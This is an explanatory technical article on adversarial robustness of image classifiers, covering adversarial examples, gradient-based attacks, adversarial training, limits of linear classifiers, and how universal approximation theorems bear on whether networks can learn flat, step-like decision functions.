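# Can neural networks be trained to produce sharp, step-like decision functions? Universal approximation and optimisation in robust classification

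## The question and its terms

A small, deliberate change to an image, often too slight for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it. The network would resist such changes if its output stayed constant close to every data point and changed only in the empty space between classes, like a step rather than a ramp. Theorems dating from 1989 guarantee that a large enough network can represent such a function, but not that training will produce one. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) drew attention to this difference in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, and suggested that networks designed to be easy to train end up producing ramps.

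### Scores, boundaries and training

Most classifiers compute a number from the input, called the score, and compare it with a threshold. In the simplest case, described in Grosse's *Linear Classification*, the input is a list of numbers x₁, …, x_D (for a picture, the brightness of each pixel) and the score is a weighted sum plus a constant, z = w₁x₁ + … + w_D·x_D + b. The classifier answers "positive" if z is at least 0 and "negative" otherwise. For example, suppose x₁ and x₂ can each be 0 or 1, both weights are 1, and the constant is −1.5. The inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) then have scores of −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.5, so the classifier answers "positive" only for (1, 1) and therefore computes logical AND.

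The decision function turns an input into a score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the predicted class changes. When the decision function is a weighted sum of two inputs, the boundary is a straight line. With more inputs, it is a hyperplane, the higher-dimensional equivalent of a line.

A neural network computes its score in layers. Each unit in a hidden layer (a layer between input and output) takes a weighted sum of the values from the layer before it and passes it through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max{0, z}, meaning z when z is positive and zero otherwise. Bengio, Courville and Goodfellow explain in *Deep learning* that ReLUs are easy to train because they are so similar to linear units. When z is positive, the slope of a ReLU is exactly 1.

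Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss function, which measures how badly the network does on the training data. Gradient descent repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, so it needs a slope to follow. The share of wrong answers, which is the quantity people care about most, has no such slope. A tiny change in the weights usually changes no answer, so the derivative is zero or undefined everywhere, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. A hard step inside a network causes the same problem as a hard step in the loss, which is one reason to doubt that gradient descent will work well with steps.

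### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In a well-known example, Goodfellow and colleagues took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence. They changed the pixel values by no more than the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record, and the network then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) prefers a wider definition that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, however large the change. The narrower definition is more useful for studying step-like functions because it limits how far the changed input can be from the original.

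The distance between two inputs is the norm of their difference. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels of a small image by 0.1, the change has size 0.1 in ℓ∞ and 2.8 in ℓ2. The ε-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within distance ε of it in the chosen norm.

Goodfellow gives a practical reason for using balls. If ε is small enough, every point in the ball around a photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat, so researchers can test a classifier on those points without labelling them by hand. The choice of norm matters. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a certain 4 and a certain 9 are only 2.83 apart in ℓ2, whereas random noise that leaves a 4 legible has an ℓ2 size of 4.8. In ℓ∞, the noise is smaller than the distance between classes. It measures 0.3,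 and the closest digits of different classes are 0.76 apart, leaving out the 1s, many of which look like 7s. Goodfellow also calls the set-up a toy game, since a real attacker has no reason to stay inside the ball.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share for which it gives the correct label at every point in the ε-ball around the input. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method does it efficiently for every network. Published figures are therefore usually bounds. An attack can miss mistakes, so accuracy under attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while a mathematical certificate gives a lower bound.

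The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method. It computes how the loss L changes with each input coordinate and moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that raises the loss, giving x + ε·sign(∇ₓL). Projected gradient descent is a stronger version that takes many smaller steps and returns to the ball whenever a step leaves it.

Adversarial training turns attacks into a training method. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

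min over θ of the average, over examples (x, y), of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct class and S for the set of changes the attacker may make. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand that attack. Ordinary training has no inner maximisation and minimises only the loss on x itself.

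### What "step-like" means

In a two-class problem with labels y = +1 and y = −1, the sign of a score f gives the prediction. The score is step-like at radius ε if, for some small tolerance τ, every data point x meets two conditions: f stays within τ of f(x) throughout the ε-ball around x, and y·f(x) is greater than τ. The score then has the correct sign throughout the ball, because y·f is above τ at x and can fall by at most τ. The score can change sign only in the gap between the balls.

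In one dimension, put a negative point at 0 and a positive point at 1, and let ε be 0.3. The function

f(x) = −1 + 5·max{0, x − 0.3} − 5·max{0, x − 0.7}

equals −1 up to x = 0.3, climbs in a straight line to +1 at x = 0.7 and stays there. It is a network with two ReLUs, it is completely flat in both balls, and it crosses zero at 0.5.

All of this requires a gap between the classes. If two points of different classes are less than 2ε apart, their balls overlap and no function can be correct throughout both. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the separation (the smallest distance between data points of different classes) in four standard image datasets. They used the ℓ∞ norm and excluded three duplicate or very noisy images from SVHN. The last column gives the separation minus 2ε, which is the room left for a step.

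| Training images | Usual ε | Separation | Room left for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.537 |
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.150 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.032 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.170 |

The gap between classes in the SVHN samples is small, but it exists. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that these measurements, made on finite samples, do not establish a gap between the classes in general. But the measurements do mean that the training images leave room for a step-like function.

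Flatness guarantees robustness, but a function can be robust without being flat. Yang and colleagues proved that whenever classes lie at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct throughout every ball of radius r around a data point. The score in their proof is a ramp. It subtracts the distance to the nearest positive point from the distance to the nearest negative point and divides the result by 2r. For the two points at 0 and 1 (so r = 0.5), the score between them is 2x − 1, which slopes all the way and crosses zero at 0.5, where the step does too. Robustness depends on the robustness margin, which is the distance from a data point to the decision boundary. Either a step-like function or a gentle ramp that bends to follow the data can secure that margin.

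For the same reason, a steep slope can do harm at the data but does none in the gap between classes. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) considers two points of different classes and a function that jumps from one value to the other at the hyperplane midway between them. The slope at the jump is infinite, so the function has no finite Lipschitz constant (the largest rate at which its output can change as the input moves). Yet the function is constant around each point out to half the distance between them. By contrast, if the score is 1 at a data point and falls by 10 per unit of distance from there, the boundary is only 0.1 away.

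A function can be step-like without being discontinuous, as the two-ReLU function is. A discontinuity also doesn't make a classifier robust if it is in the wrong place. A classifier that jumps from negative to positive at x = 0.05 classifies both points correctly, but it misclassifies the negative point if that point is moved just over 0.05 in the positive direction.

### Why a step on top of the score does not help

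Networks usually output a probability. For two classes, they compute it by applying the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to the score z. Multiplying z by 100 turns the probability into almost a hard step from 0 to 1, but does not make the classifier more robust.

Suppose an input has 100 features, each +1 or −1, and that positive examples tend to have more +1s. The classifier adds up the features and answers "positive" if the sum is above 0. A positive example with sixty +1s and forty −1s scores 20, so it is classified correctly. If an attacker lowers every feature by 0.5, the score drops by 50 to −30 and the prediction becomes wrong. Applying a logistic function or a hard step to the score doesn't prevent this. The logistic output goes from almost exactly 1 to almost exactly 0, and the step output goes from +1 to −1. In all three versions, lowering each feature by only 0.2 is enough to reach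 the boundary. More generally, applying any increasing function h leaves the boundary in the same place, because h(z) is above h(0) exactly when z is above 0. A hard step placed at 0 follows the same rule.

If the hard step is applied to each feature before adding, the sixty features that the attacker pushed down to 0.5 round back to +1, the forty at −1.5 round back to −1, and the sum is 20 again. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, proved a general version of this, with n features that each agree with the label 51% of the time. Simple addition gives a clean error that shrinks exponentially as n grows, but an attacker with ε = ½ defeats it with high probability. Rounding first brings the error under attack back down to the clean error. Nakkiran concedes that the trick is special to features with two natural values, since rounding can then undo any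 perturbation smaller than 1. Photographs don't have such features. Still, the example shows that a step must act before the network adds up the evidence from many features, or in some other way leave the score flat around each data point.

OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) reaches the same conclusion through a thought experiment. In it, an image classifier that used to report "99.9% airplane, 0.1% cat" now reports only "airplane". A tiny change to the image no longer changes the output, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But the model still mislabels as "cat" every image it mislabelled that way before. The attacker can also train their own smooth model, find adversarial examples for it, and try them on the original, which very often works.

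Gradient masking makes a network's gradients useless to an attacker without moving the decision boundary away from the data. It complicates any attempt to detect steps by measuring slopes. A slope of zero at a data point shows only that infinitesimal changes to the input don't affect the output, whereas a step-like function is flat across the whole ball around that point. OpenAI reported in 2017 that adversarial training sometimes produced only this local flatness. The evidence was that adversarial examples made for another model often succeeded where a direct attack failed.

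### Where the question comes from

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because neural networks are too linear, whereas earlier explanations had attributed them to the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. A weighted sum over thousands of pixels can change a lot when each pixel changes a little. Designers had chosen ReLUs and similar units because near-linear behaviour makes training easier. Sigmoid units level off at both ends, but practitioners carefully tuned networks to keep these units in their near-linear middle range.

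Goodfellow and colleagues wrote that shallow linear models cannot "become constant near training points while also assigning different outputs to different training points". If a weighted sum is constant throughout a ball around one point, every weight must be zero, so the score is the same everywhere. A network with a hidden layer does not have this limitation, because by the universal approximation theorem it can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired if it has enough units. Goodfellow and colleagues added that the theorem does not establish whether a training algorithm will find a function with both properties, and that ordinary supervised training does not require one.

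Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways in which learning can fail even though the network can represent the right function. The optimiser may be unable to find the weights that produce it, or training may settle on a different function that fits the same data. A better optimiser would help with the first problem, but the second requires changing what training rewards. The textbook describes adversarial training in those terms, as encouraging the network to be locally constant near the training data.

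In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, but their longer-term hope was better optimisation. They saw a tension between models that are easy to train because they are linear and models that use nonlinear effects to resist attack, and conjectured that "more powerful optimization methods" might one day overcome it. Their direct evidence for the tension was slim. They had tried several models with quadratic units, including deep networks of radial basis functions (units that respond only near a particular template), and every model nonlinear enough to resist attack had high training error. These failures do not establish whether a better optimiser would have succeeded.

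In *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training*, a guest lecture at Berkeley, Goodfellow (2016) says that linear models "cannot learn a step function", so adversarial training does little more for them than weight decay, a penalty on large weights. He says that neural networks can represent either the right function or the wrong one, but maximum likelihood, the standard training objective, does not make them learn the right one. He then writes "But we can fix that..." and introduces adversarial training on the next slide.

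## Why linear classifiers fail against many small changes

A linear classifier is the simplest case of the problem Goodfellow and colleagues described, because a few lines of algebra are enough to derive the strongest attack on it.

### How small changes add up

Write the score as w·x + b, where w·x is shorthand for the weighted sum w₁x₁ + … + w_n·x_n. An attacker may change each coordinate by up to ε in either direction. To lower the score as far as possible, they subtract ε wherever the weight is positive and add ε wherever it is negative. Each coordinate then lowers the score by ε|w_i|, and the total fall is

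ε(|w₁| + … + |w_n|) = ε‖w‖₁ = εmn

where m is the average size of a weight and ‖w‖₁, the ℓ1 norm, is the sum of the weights' sizes. The ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε however many coordinates there are, but the fall in the score grows in proportion to n.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of n = 150,528 numbers. If an attacker changes each of them by ε = 0.007 to push a linear classifier's score in one direction, the score moves by about 1,054 times the average weight magnitude, m. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by ε·m·√n, or only 2.7m, if the weights are similar in magnitude. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) proves more generally that the random noise a linear classifier tolerates is larger than the smallest change that fools it by a factor proportional to √n.

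Goodfellow and colleagues tried the fast gradient sign method on logistic regression, which passes a linear score through the logistic function to get a probability. They trained the model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified digits. When they shifted every pixel by 0.25, on a scale where black and white are 1 apart, it misclassified 99%. For a linear classifier, this attack finds the worst possible change within that limit. The change is easy to see, but people can still read the digits.

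Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the derivation ignores how the clean score w·x grows with n. If the weights and pixels keep the same distribution, the clean score grows in proportion to n, as does the change an attack makes to it, so their ratio stays the same. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear support vector machine (a classifier that keeps its boundary as far as it can from the nearest examples) at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took changes with an ℓ2 size of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. This is about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so having fifty times as many pixels did not make the classifier easier to fool.

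They also constructed a task on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is all black in one class and all white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half, so an attacker can reach the boundary only by turning the right half grey, and a person couldn't classify that image either.

The objection is correct, but it doesn't dispose of the argument. A linear classifier labels x correctly throughout its ε-ball exactly when

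y(w·x + b) > ε‖w‖₁

Dividing both sides by ‖w‖₁ shows that robustness depends on the amount of evidence per unit of weight. Enlarging a digit repeats the same evidence across more pixels, so the amount per pixel doesn't change. High dimension makes a classifier vulnerable when its accuracy comes from adding up many coordinates that each carry very little evidence. The sum can then be reliable even though changing each coordinate by an ε much smaller than the coordinates themselves is enough to reverse its sign.

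### Training a linear classifier on attacked inputs

Adversarial training has an exact formula in this setting. Let z = y(w·x + b) be the score counted in the correct direction. The ordinary logistic loss is log(1 + e^(−z)), which falls as z rises. The worst attack lowers z by ε‖w‖₁ on every example, so the loss under attack is

log(1 + e^(ε‖w‖₁ − z))

The formula printed by Goodfellow and colleagues multiplies the ε‖w‖₁ term by y, which is correct only for positive examples. *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training* (Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form.

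This resembles an ℓ1 penalty, which adds λ‖w‖₁ to the loss to discourage large weights, but adversarial training puts the term inside the logarithm. Suppose ε‖w‖₁ is 2. For an example with z = 1, the attack raises the loss from 0.31 to 1.31. For an example with z = 10, it raises the loss by only 0.0003. The penalty therefore fades on examples that the classifier gets right by a wide margin, whereas an ordinary ℓ1 penalty adds the same amount to the loss for every example. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) describes adversarial training geometrically as shifting the data relative to the loss, and weight decay as rescaling the loss.

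Goodfellow and colleagues trained multi-layer networks on MNIST and got good results from adversarial training with ε = 0.25. When they instead used an ℓ1 penalty on the first layer, a coefficient of just 0.0025 left the network stuck at over 5% error on its training data.

The penalty can make a linear classifier more robust by changing which features it uses. If one feature always equals the label and a hundred others average only 0.1 in the label's direction, a unit of weight on the strong feature adds 1 to the score, while a unit spread over the weak features adds 0.1 on average. The attacker can subtract ε per unit of weight in either case, so training moves weight to the strong feature. Ribeiro and colleagues note that ℓ∞ adversarial training behaves like Lasso, a regression method whose ℓ1 penalty sets many weights to exactly zero.

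But the result is still a weighted sum with the same slope everywhere, so better optimisation cannot turn it into a step. The loss under attack is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum above the best value. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (Feng and Paudice, 2026) shows that if some hyperplane separates the classes even under attack, gradient descent with any constant step size brings the direction of the weights to the one with the largest ℓ2 margin over all the attacked inputs. Convergence is very slow, because the distance from that direction shrinks like ln ln t / ln t, which only falls from 0.28 to 0.19 between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000. Meanwhile the weights keep growing, which makes the logistic output steeper without making the score flat anywhere.

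### A task where adding fails and rounding works

Reweighting helps only if some features are stronger than others. In Nakkiran's first construction, each feature is ±1 and agrees with the label 51% of the time, so all are equally weak.

For a positive example with n = 40,000, each coordinate averages 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02, so the sum averages 800. Its standard deviation is about 200, so zero is four standard deviations below the mean and the sum has the wrong sign in only about one in 30,000 examples. An attacker who lowers every coordinate by 0.03 lowers the sum by 1,200, to an average of −400, and the classifier then gets only 2.3% of examples right. Random noise of up to 0.03 per coordinate would typically move the sum by only 3 or 4.

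Rounding each coordinate before adding brings the error under attack back to one in 30,000.

Nakkiran proves that no other choice of weights rescues the linear classifier. After the attack, the classifier is right only if the weighted sum of the terms y·x_i exceeds ε‖w‖₁. The mean of that sum is at most 0.02‖w‖₁. If ε is above 0.02, the sum therefore has to beat its own mean by at least (ε − 0.02)‖w‖₁. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often a sum of independent bounded terms strays far from its mean, puts the probability of this at no more than

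exp(−(ε − 0.02)²·‖w‖₁² / (2‖w‖₂²))

Since ‖w‖₁ ≥ ‖w‖₂, this is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²/2) for any weights and any n. At ε = ½ the bound is 0.89, so every linear classifier has an error of at least 11% under attack.

Nakkiran's text gives the mean of each coordinate as 0.01, but the correct value is 0.02. It also states the theorem for every ε between 0.01 and 1, but with the correct mean the theorem holds only when ε is at least 0.02. At ε = 0.015, the unweighted sum of the coordinates still favours the correct class by an average of 0.005 per coordinate, so its robust accuracy approaches 100% as n grows.

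The 11% is a weak guarantee because it has to cover classifiers that use a single coordinate. These are hard to attack, since an attacker must change that coordinate by a full 1 to flip the answer, but they are barely better than guessing. Using more coordinates raises clean accuracy and lowers robust accuracy, as a calculation for ε = 0.03 shows:

| Coordinates added up | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, plain sum | Robust accuracy, rounding first |
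|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 51% | 51% |
| 2,500 | 84% | 31% | 84% |
| 10,000 | 97.7% | 16% | 97.7% |
| 40,000 | 99.997% | 2.3% | 99.997% |

Nakkiran proves a general form of this trade-off for classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1. The error under attack, plus the clean error raised to some positive power that depends only on ε, is at least 1, so as the clean error approaches 0, the error under attack must approach 100%.

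Other researchers had suggested that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness might be inherent in classification tasks. In Nakkiran's example, it comes entirely from the restriction to linear classifiers, since the last column of the table shows no trade-off. Rounding also takes little computation, unlike the robust classifier in Nakkiran's second construction.

### How many examples a robust classifier needs

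Nakkiran's classifier is designed to treat +1 as evidence for the positive class. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues had already studied a version in which this must be learned from examples, in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). In their Bernoulli model, the positive class has a hidden pattern of +1s and −1s, and the negative class has the opposite pattern. Each coordinate of an example matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ. Nakkiran's task is the case where the positive class's pattern is all +1s and τ is 0.01.

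Schmidt and colleagues show that once ε exceeds 3τ, every linear classifier has an error of at least 1/6 under attack, no matter how much data it was trained on. For Nakkiran's task, this raises the guaranteed error to about 17% for any ε above 0.03. Their proof splits each coordinate's evidence into two parts. The first is 1 with probability 2τ and 0 otherwise, and the second is symmetric around zero. With probability at least 1/3, the weighted sum of the first parts is at most 3τ‖w‖₁. With probability at least 1/2, the weighted sum of the second parts is at most zero. Both happen at least 1/6 of the time, and the attacker can then make the classifier err.

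Below that limit a robust linear classifier can exist, but finding it takes more data than getting a low clean error. Suppose there are 40,000 coordinates and τ is 0.087, so that each coordinate agrees with the pattern 58.7% of the time. A learner can get the clean error below 1% from one labelled example, by using that example multiplied by its label as the weights. On a new example, the score favours the correct label by about 1,200 on average, with a standard deviation of about 200. That average lead is only 0.03 per coordinate, so an attack with ε above 0.03 usually succeeds. With the true pattern as weights, the lead would be 0.17 per coordinate. A linear learner needs more examples to raise the lead from 0.03 towards 0.17.

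In general, with n coordinates, a linear learner needs at least on the order of ε²n/log n examples to bring its robust error clearly below one half. Schmidt and colleagues focus on the case where τ shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), which makes the classes just distinct enough to learn from one example. If ε is comparable to τ, the linear learner then needs about √n/log n examples. A learner that first rounds every coordinate to +1 or −1 still needs only one example, and its robust error is below 1% for every ε under 1.

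The benefit of rounding depends on the data. In a second model, the inputs in each class are normally distributed around that class's average, with noise in every coordinate. One example is again enough for a clean error below 1%. But Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning method, linear or not, needs at least about ε²√n/log n examples to be robust, and that a linear classifier built from the average of the examples comes within a logarithmic factor of this limit. Rounding doesn't help because the coordinates vary continuously, so there are no fixed values to round them to. After a few examples, the learner's best estimate of the difference between the classes is small in every coordinate, so an attacker can subtract it and leave the learner unable to tell the classes apart. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) later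 derived the best possible robust classifiers for two and three Gaussian classes, and found that robustness reduces clean accuracy more when one class is more common than another.

MNIST digits are closer to the Bernoulli model, since most of their pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed one that computes two numbers for each pixel x:

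max{0, x − ε} and max{0, x − (1 − ε)}

Subtracting the second ReLU from the first gives 0 for any pixel up to ε and 1 − 2ε for any pixel above 1 − ε, so later layers can use the two to build a step that is flat at both ends. Networks with this layer needed far fewer examples to become robust. At ε = 0.1, adding the layer brought robustness close to the best results of the time, with no change to the training algorithm.

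The original first layer could have represented the same thresholds, so fixing the layer only restricted the network, and the gain can't have come from extra capacity. Fixing the layer helped because training no longer had to find the step, which adversarial training on MNIST sometimes finds on its own.

The same idea made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose photographs contain many intermediate pixel values. Adversarial training fitted the whole CIFAR-10 training set even under attack, but accuracy on attacked test images was only 47%, compared with about 87% on clean ones. The optimiser found a function that withstood the attack around the training points but did not generalise to new photographs, as Schmidt and colleagues would expect if the dataset is too small.

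### Robustness from curved boundaries

Rounding isn't the only way out. Fawzi and colleagues compared linear classifiers with quadratic ones, which add up products of pairs of coordinates. They measured robustness as the average ℓ2 distance from an input to the decision boundary. For a linear classifier with b = 0 and equally common classes, they proved that this distance is at most

½‖μ₁ − μ₂‖₂ + 2M·R

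where μ₁ and μ₂ are the average inputs of the two classes, M is the largest length an input can have, and R is the classifier's error rate. If the class averages are close together, an accurate linear classifier must be fragile, whatever method trained it.

Their example uses tiny images containing a single line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. They also make every pixel slightly brighter (by a) in the vertical class and slightly darker (by a) in the horizontal class. In a 2 × 2 image, call the left column x₁, x₂ and the right column x₃, x₄. A linear classifier can get every image right, but only by using the overall brightness. With a = 0.05, the most robust of these classifiers has its boundary just 0.1 away from each image. The quadratic score

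x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ − x₁x₃ − x₂x₄ = (x₁ − x₄)(x₂ − x₃)

compares diagonally opposite pixels, so the overall brightness cancels out. It equals +1 for every vertical line and −1 for every horizontal one, and its boundary is 0.71 away. This score is not flat around the images. It is robust because multiplying lets it respond to the direction of the line.

Fawzi and colleagues then trained support vector machines on two real tasks, telling 4s from 5s in MNIST and aeroplanes from cars in CIFAR-10. They scaled every image to length 1. The RBF classifier in the table uses narrow radial basis functions, which make it very flexible.

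| Classifier | Digits: test error | Digits: distance to boundary | Photographs: test error | Photographs: distance to boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the nearest image of the other class was on average 0.72 away for the digits and 0.39 away for the photographs. More flexible classifiers were clearly more robust on the digits. On the photographs they were more accurate but hardly more robust. Fawzi and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the robustness of quadratic classifiers, which is 1.4 for the digits and 0.87 for the photographs. Both limits are larger than the distance to the other class, so the theorem does not rule out a robust quadratic classifier, but it does not show that one exists either.

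The proofs that linear classifiers must fail don't apply directly to deep networks on photographs. They would carry over only to the extent that a deep network's score is nearly linear around the data, which has to be measured. Tanay and Griffin saw a reason to doubt that they carry over, because the attacks look different. The change that fools a linear classifier on 3s and 7s is plainly visible and looks like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the change that fooled GoogLeNet was invisible and looked like noise.

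## What universal approximation theorems guarantee

A hidden layer removes the restrictions of a linear score. With one hidden layer of N units, the score is

G(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N·σ(w_N·x + b_N)

where σ is the activation function, meaning the fixed nonlinear function that each unit applies. Universal approximation theorems establish which functions G can come close to when N can be as large as necessary.

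### The theorems and two kinds of closeness

Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, proved that for every continuous function f on the unit cube [0, 1]^d and every η > 0, some network G with one hidden layer satisfies |G(x) − f(x)| < η at every point x of the cube. This is called uniform approximation. The network's activation function σ can be any continuous function that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right, such as the logistic function.

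In the same year, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White published *Multilayer Feedforward Networks Are Universal Approximators*. Their σ has the same two limits and never decreases, but it may jump. They proved uniform closeness for continuous functions on any closed and bounded region. They also proved a weaker kind of closeness for all Borel measurable functions, which include hard steps. For any such f, any η > 0 and any probability distribution over inputs chosen in advance, some G differs from f by more than η with probability less than η.

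ReLUs grow without bound, so neither theorem covers them directly. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks with a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved a more general result. If an activation function is bounded on every bounded interval and doesn't have too many discontinuities, a network with one hidden layer can uniformly approximate every continuous function if and only if the activation is not a polynomial. A polynomial of degree k fails because any sum of such units is also a polynomial of degree at most k. ReLUs meet all three conditions, so this theorem covers them.

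No continuous network can be uniformly close to a hard step. Suppose f jumps from −1 to +1 at 0.5, and a continuous network G stays within η of f everywhere. Just left of 0.5, G is at most −1 + η, and just right of 0.5 it is at least 1 − η. Since G is continuous, both bounds hold at 0.5, which is possible only if η is at least 1. The worst-case error is therefore at least half the height of the jump, however many units the network has.

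Networks can approximate step functions under the weaker kind of closeness. The result of Hornik and colleagues shows this, as does Cybenko's proof that G can come within η of any classifier's output except on a region of volume less than η. But this is no use for robustness, because an attacker can look for inputs in the exceptional region. In CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.031 is a 3,072-dimensional box with sides of 0.062, and the balls around all 50,000 training images together fill less than 10^(−3700) of the cube. A network could be wrong everywhere in these balls and still satisfy Cybenko's condition for any practical η.

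Robustness must therefore come from uniform closeness to a continuous function, which is possible whenever there is a gap between the classes. If points of different classes are more than 2ε apart, some continuous function equals +1 throughout the ε-ball of every positive point and −1 throughout the ε-ball of every negative one. If a network stays within η of this function, with η below 1/3, its score varies by at most 2η inside each ball. The score also has the correct sign and a size of at least 1 − η, which is more than 2η. The network is therefore step-like and makes no errors anywhere in the balls.

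### Building a step from ReLUs

The two-ReLU function that separated the points at 0 and 1 is one case of a general ramp:

s(x) = [ReLU(x + δ) − ReLU(x − δ)] / (2δ)

This ramp rises from 0 at −δ to 1 at δ. It differs from a hard step at 0 only between those two points, and that interval has to fit inside the gap between classes.

A narrower ramp requires larger weights. Each ReLU has an output weight of size 1/(2δ), which is 5 for δ = 0.1, 50 for δ = 0.01 and 500 for δ = 0.001. Because a·ReLU(z) = ReLU(a·z) for any positive a, the input and output weights can instead each have size 1/√(2δ). For δ = 0.001, each is then about 22, but their product is still 500.

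Other activations also need large weights. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) imitates a step by multiplying the input of a function that levels off by a large number. A logistic unit's output is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 once its input is beyond ±4.6, so it needs an input weight of 92 to make that change over a distance of 0.1. Unlike the ReLU ramp, it never becomes completely flat.

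In d dimensions, a network can combine ramps into a bump over a box. For each coordinate, take a ramp that rises just before the box begins and subtract one that rises just after it ends. The difference, T_i, is 1 inside the box's range for that coordinate and 0 a little way outside it. Then

B(x) = ReLU(T₁ + … + T_d − (d − 1))

is 1 when every coordinate is in range. If even one T_i is 0, the sum is at most d − 1, so B is 0. Each T_i uses four ReLUs, so the bump takes 4d + 1 ReLUs in two hidden layers.

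A single hidden layer of ReLUs can't produce an isolated bump when d is 2 or more, because each ReLU bends the score along an entire hyperplane, which extends far outside any box. The theorem of Leshno and colleagues guarantees that one hidden layer can still approximate the bump within a bounded region. The layer does so by making many of these bends nearly cancel.

The number of boxes depends on the function the network has to approximate. For an arbitrary continuous function on the d-dimensional unit cube, one can divide the cube into (1/h)^d boxes with sides of length h. For MNIST, whose images have 784 pixels, even h = 0.5 gives 2^784 boxes, or about 10^236.

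Robustness on a training set takes only one box per image, since an ε-ball in ℓ∞ is itself a box. To tell even digits from odd ones, a network can add up the bumps for all the even digits, subtract the bumps for all the odd ones, and use two more ReLUs to cap the result at −1 and +1 where bumps of the same class overlap. For the 60,000 training images, this takes about 188 million ReLUs. The resulting network is correct and constant throughout the ε-ball around each training image.

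### How steep the function has to be

When classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be robust without a narrow, steep ramp, so it may not need large weights. The distance-based score in the proof by Yang and colleagues has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/r. Its absolute value is at least 1 at each data point, and moving the point by less than r changes the score by less than 1, so the sign can't change.

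For more than two classes, the classifier divides the distance to each class by r and chooses the class with the smallest result. At a data point, the correct class has a value of 0 and every other class has a value of at least 2. Within distance r of that point, the correct class's value is at most 1 and the others are at least 1, so the correct class still has the smallest value, except for a possible tie at a distance of exactly r.

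A function that scores +1 and −1 at the two closest points of different classes must have a slope of at least 1/r somewhere between them, because it changes by 2 over a distance of 2r. A step-like function needs a steeper slope because it must make the same change within the smaller gap between the edges of the two balls. The table gives both minimum slopes, calculated from the measured separations in ℓ∞ distance with pixel values between 0 and 1.

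| Training images | Usual ε | Scores of ±1 at the images | Scores of ±1 throughout the ε-balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 9.4 | 13.3 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 21 | 63 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 11.1 | 11.8 |

With a slope of 9.4, changing every pixel by 0.01 moves the score by at most 0.094, while the scores of the two classes differ by 2. Making the function completely flat in the balls raises the required slope by less than half for three of the four datasets. For SVHN the slope triples, because the balls take up most of the gap. The bump network above is much steeper near the corners of its boxes, where all d coordinates can lower the sum at once, but these steep regions lie outside the balls.

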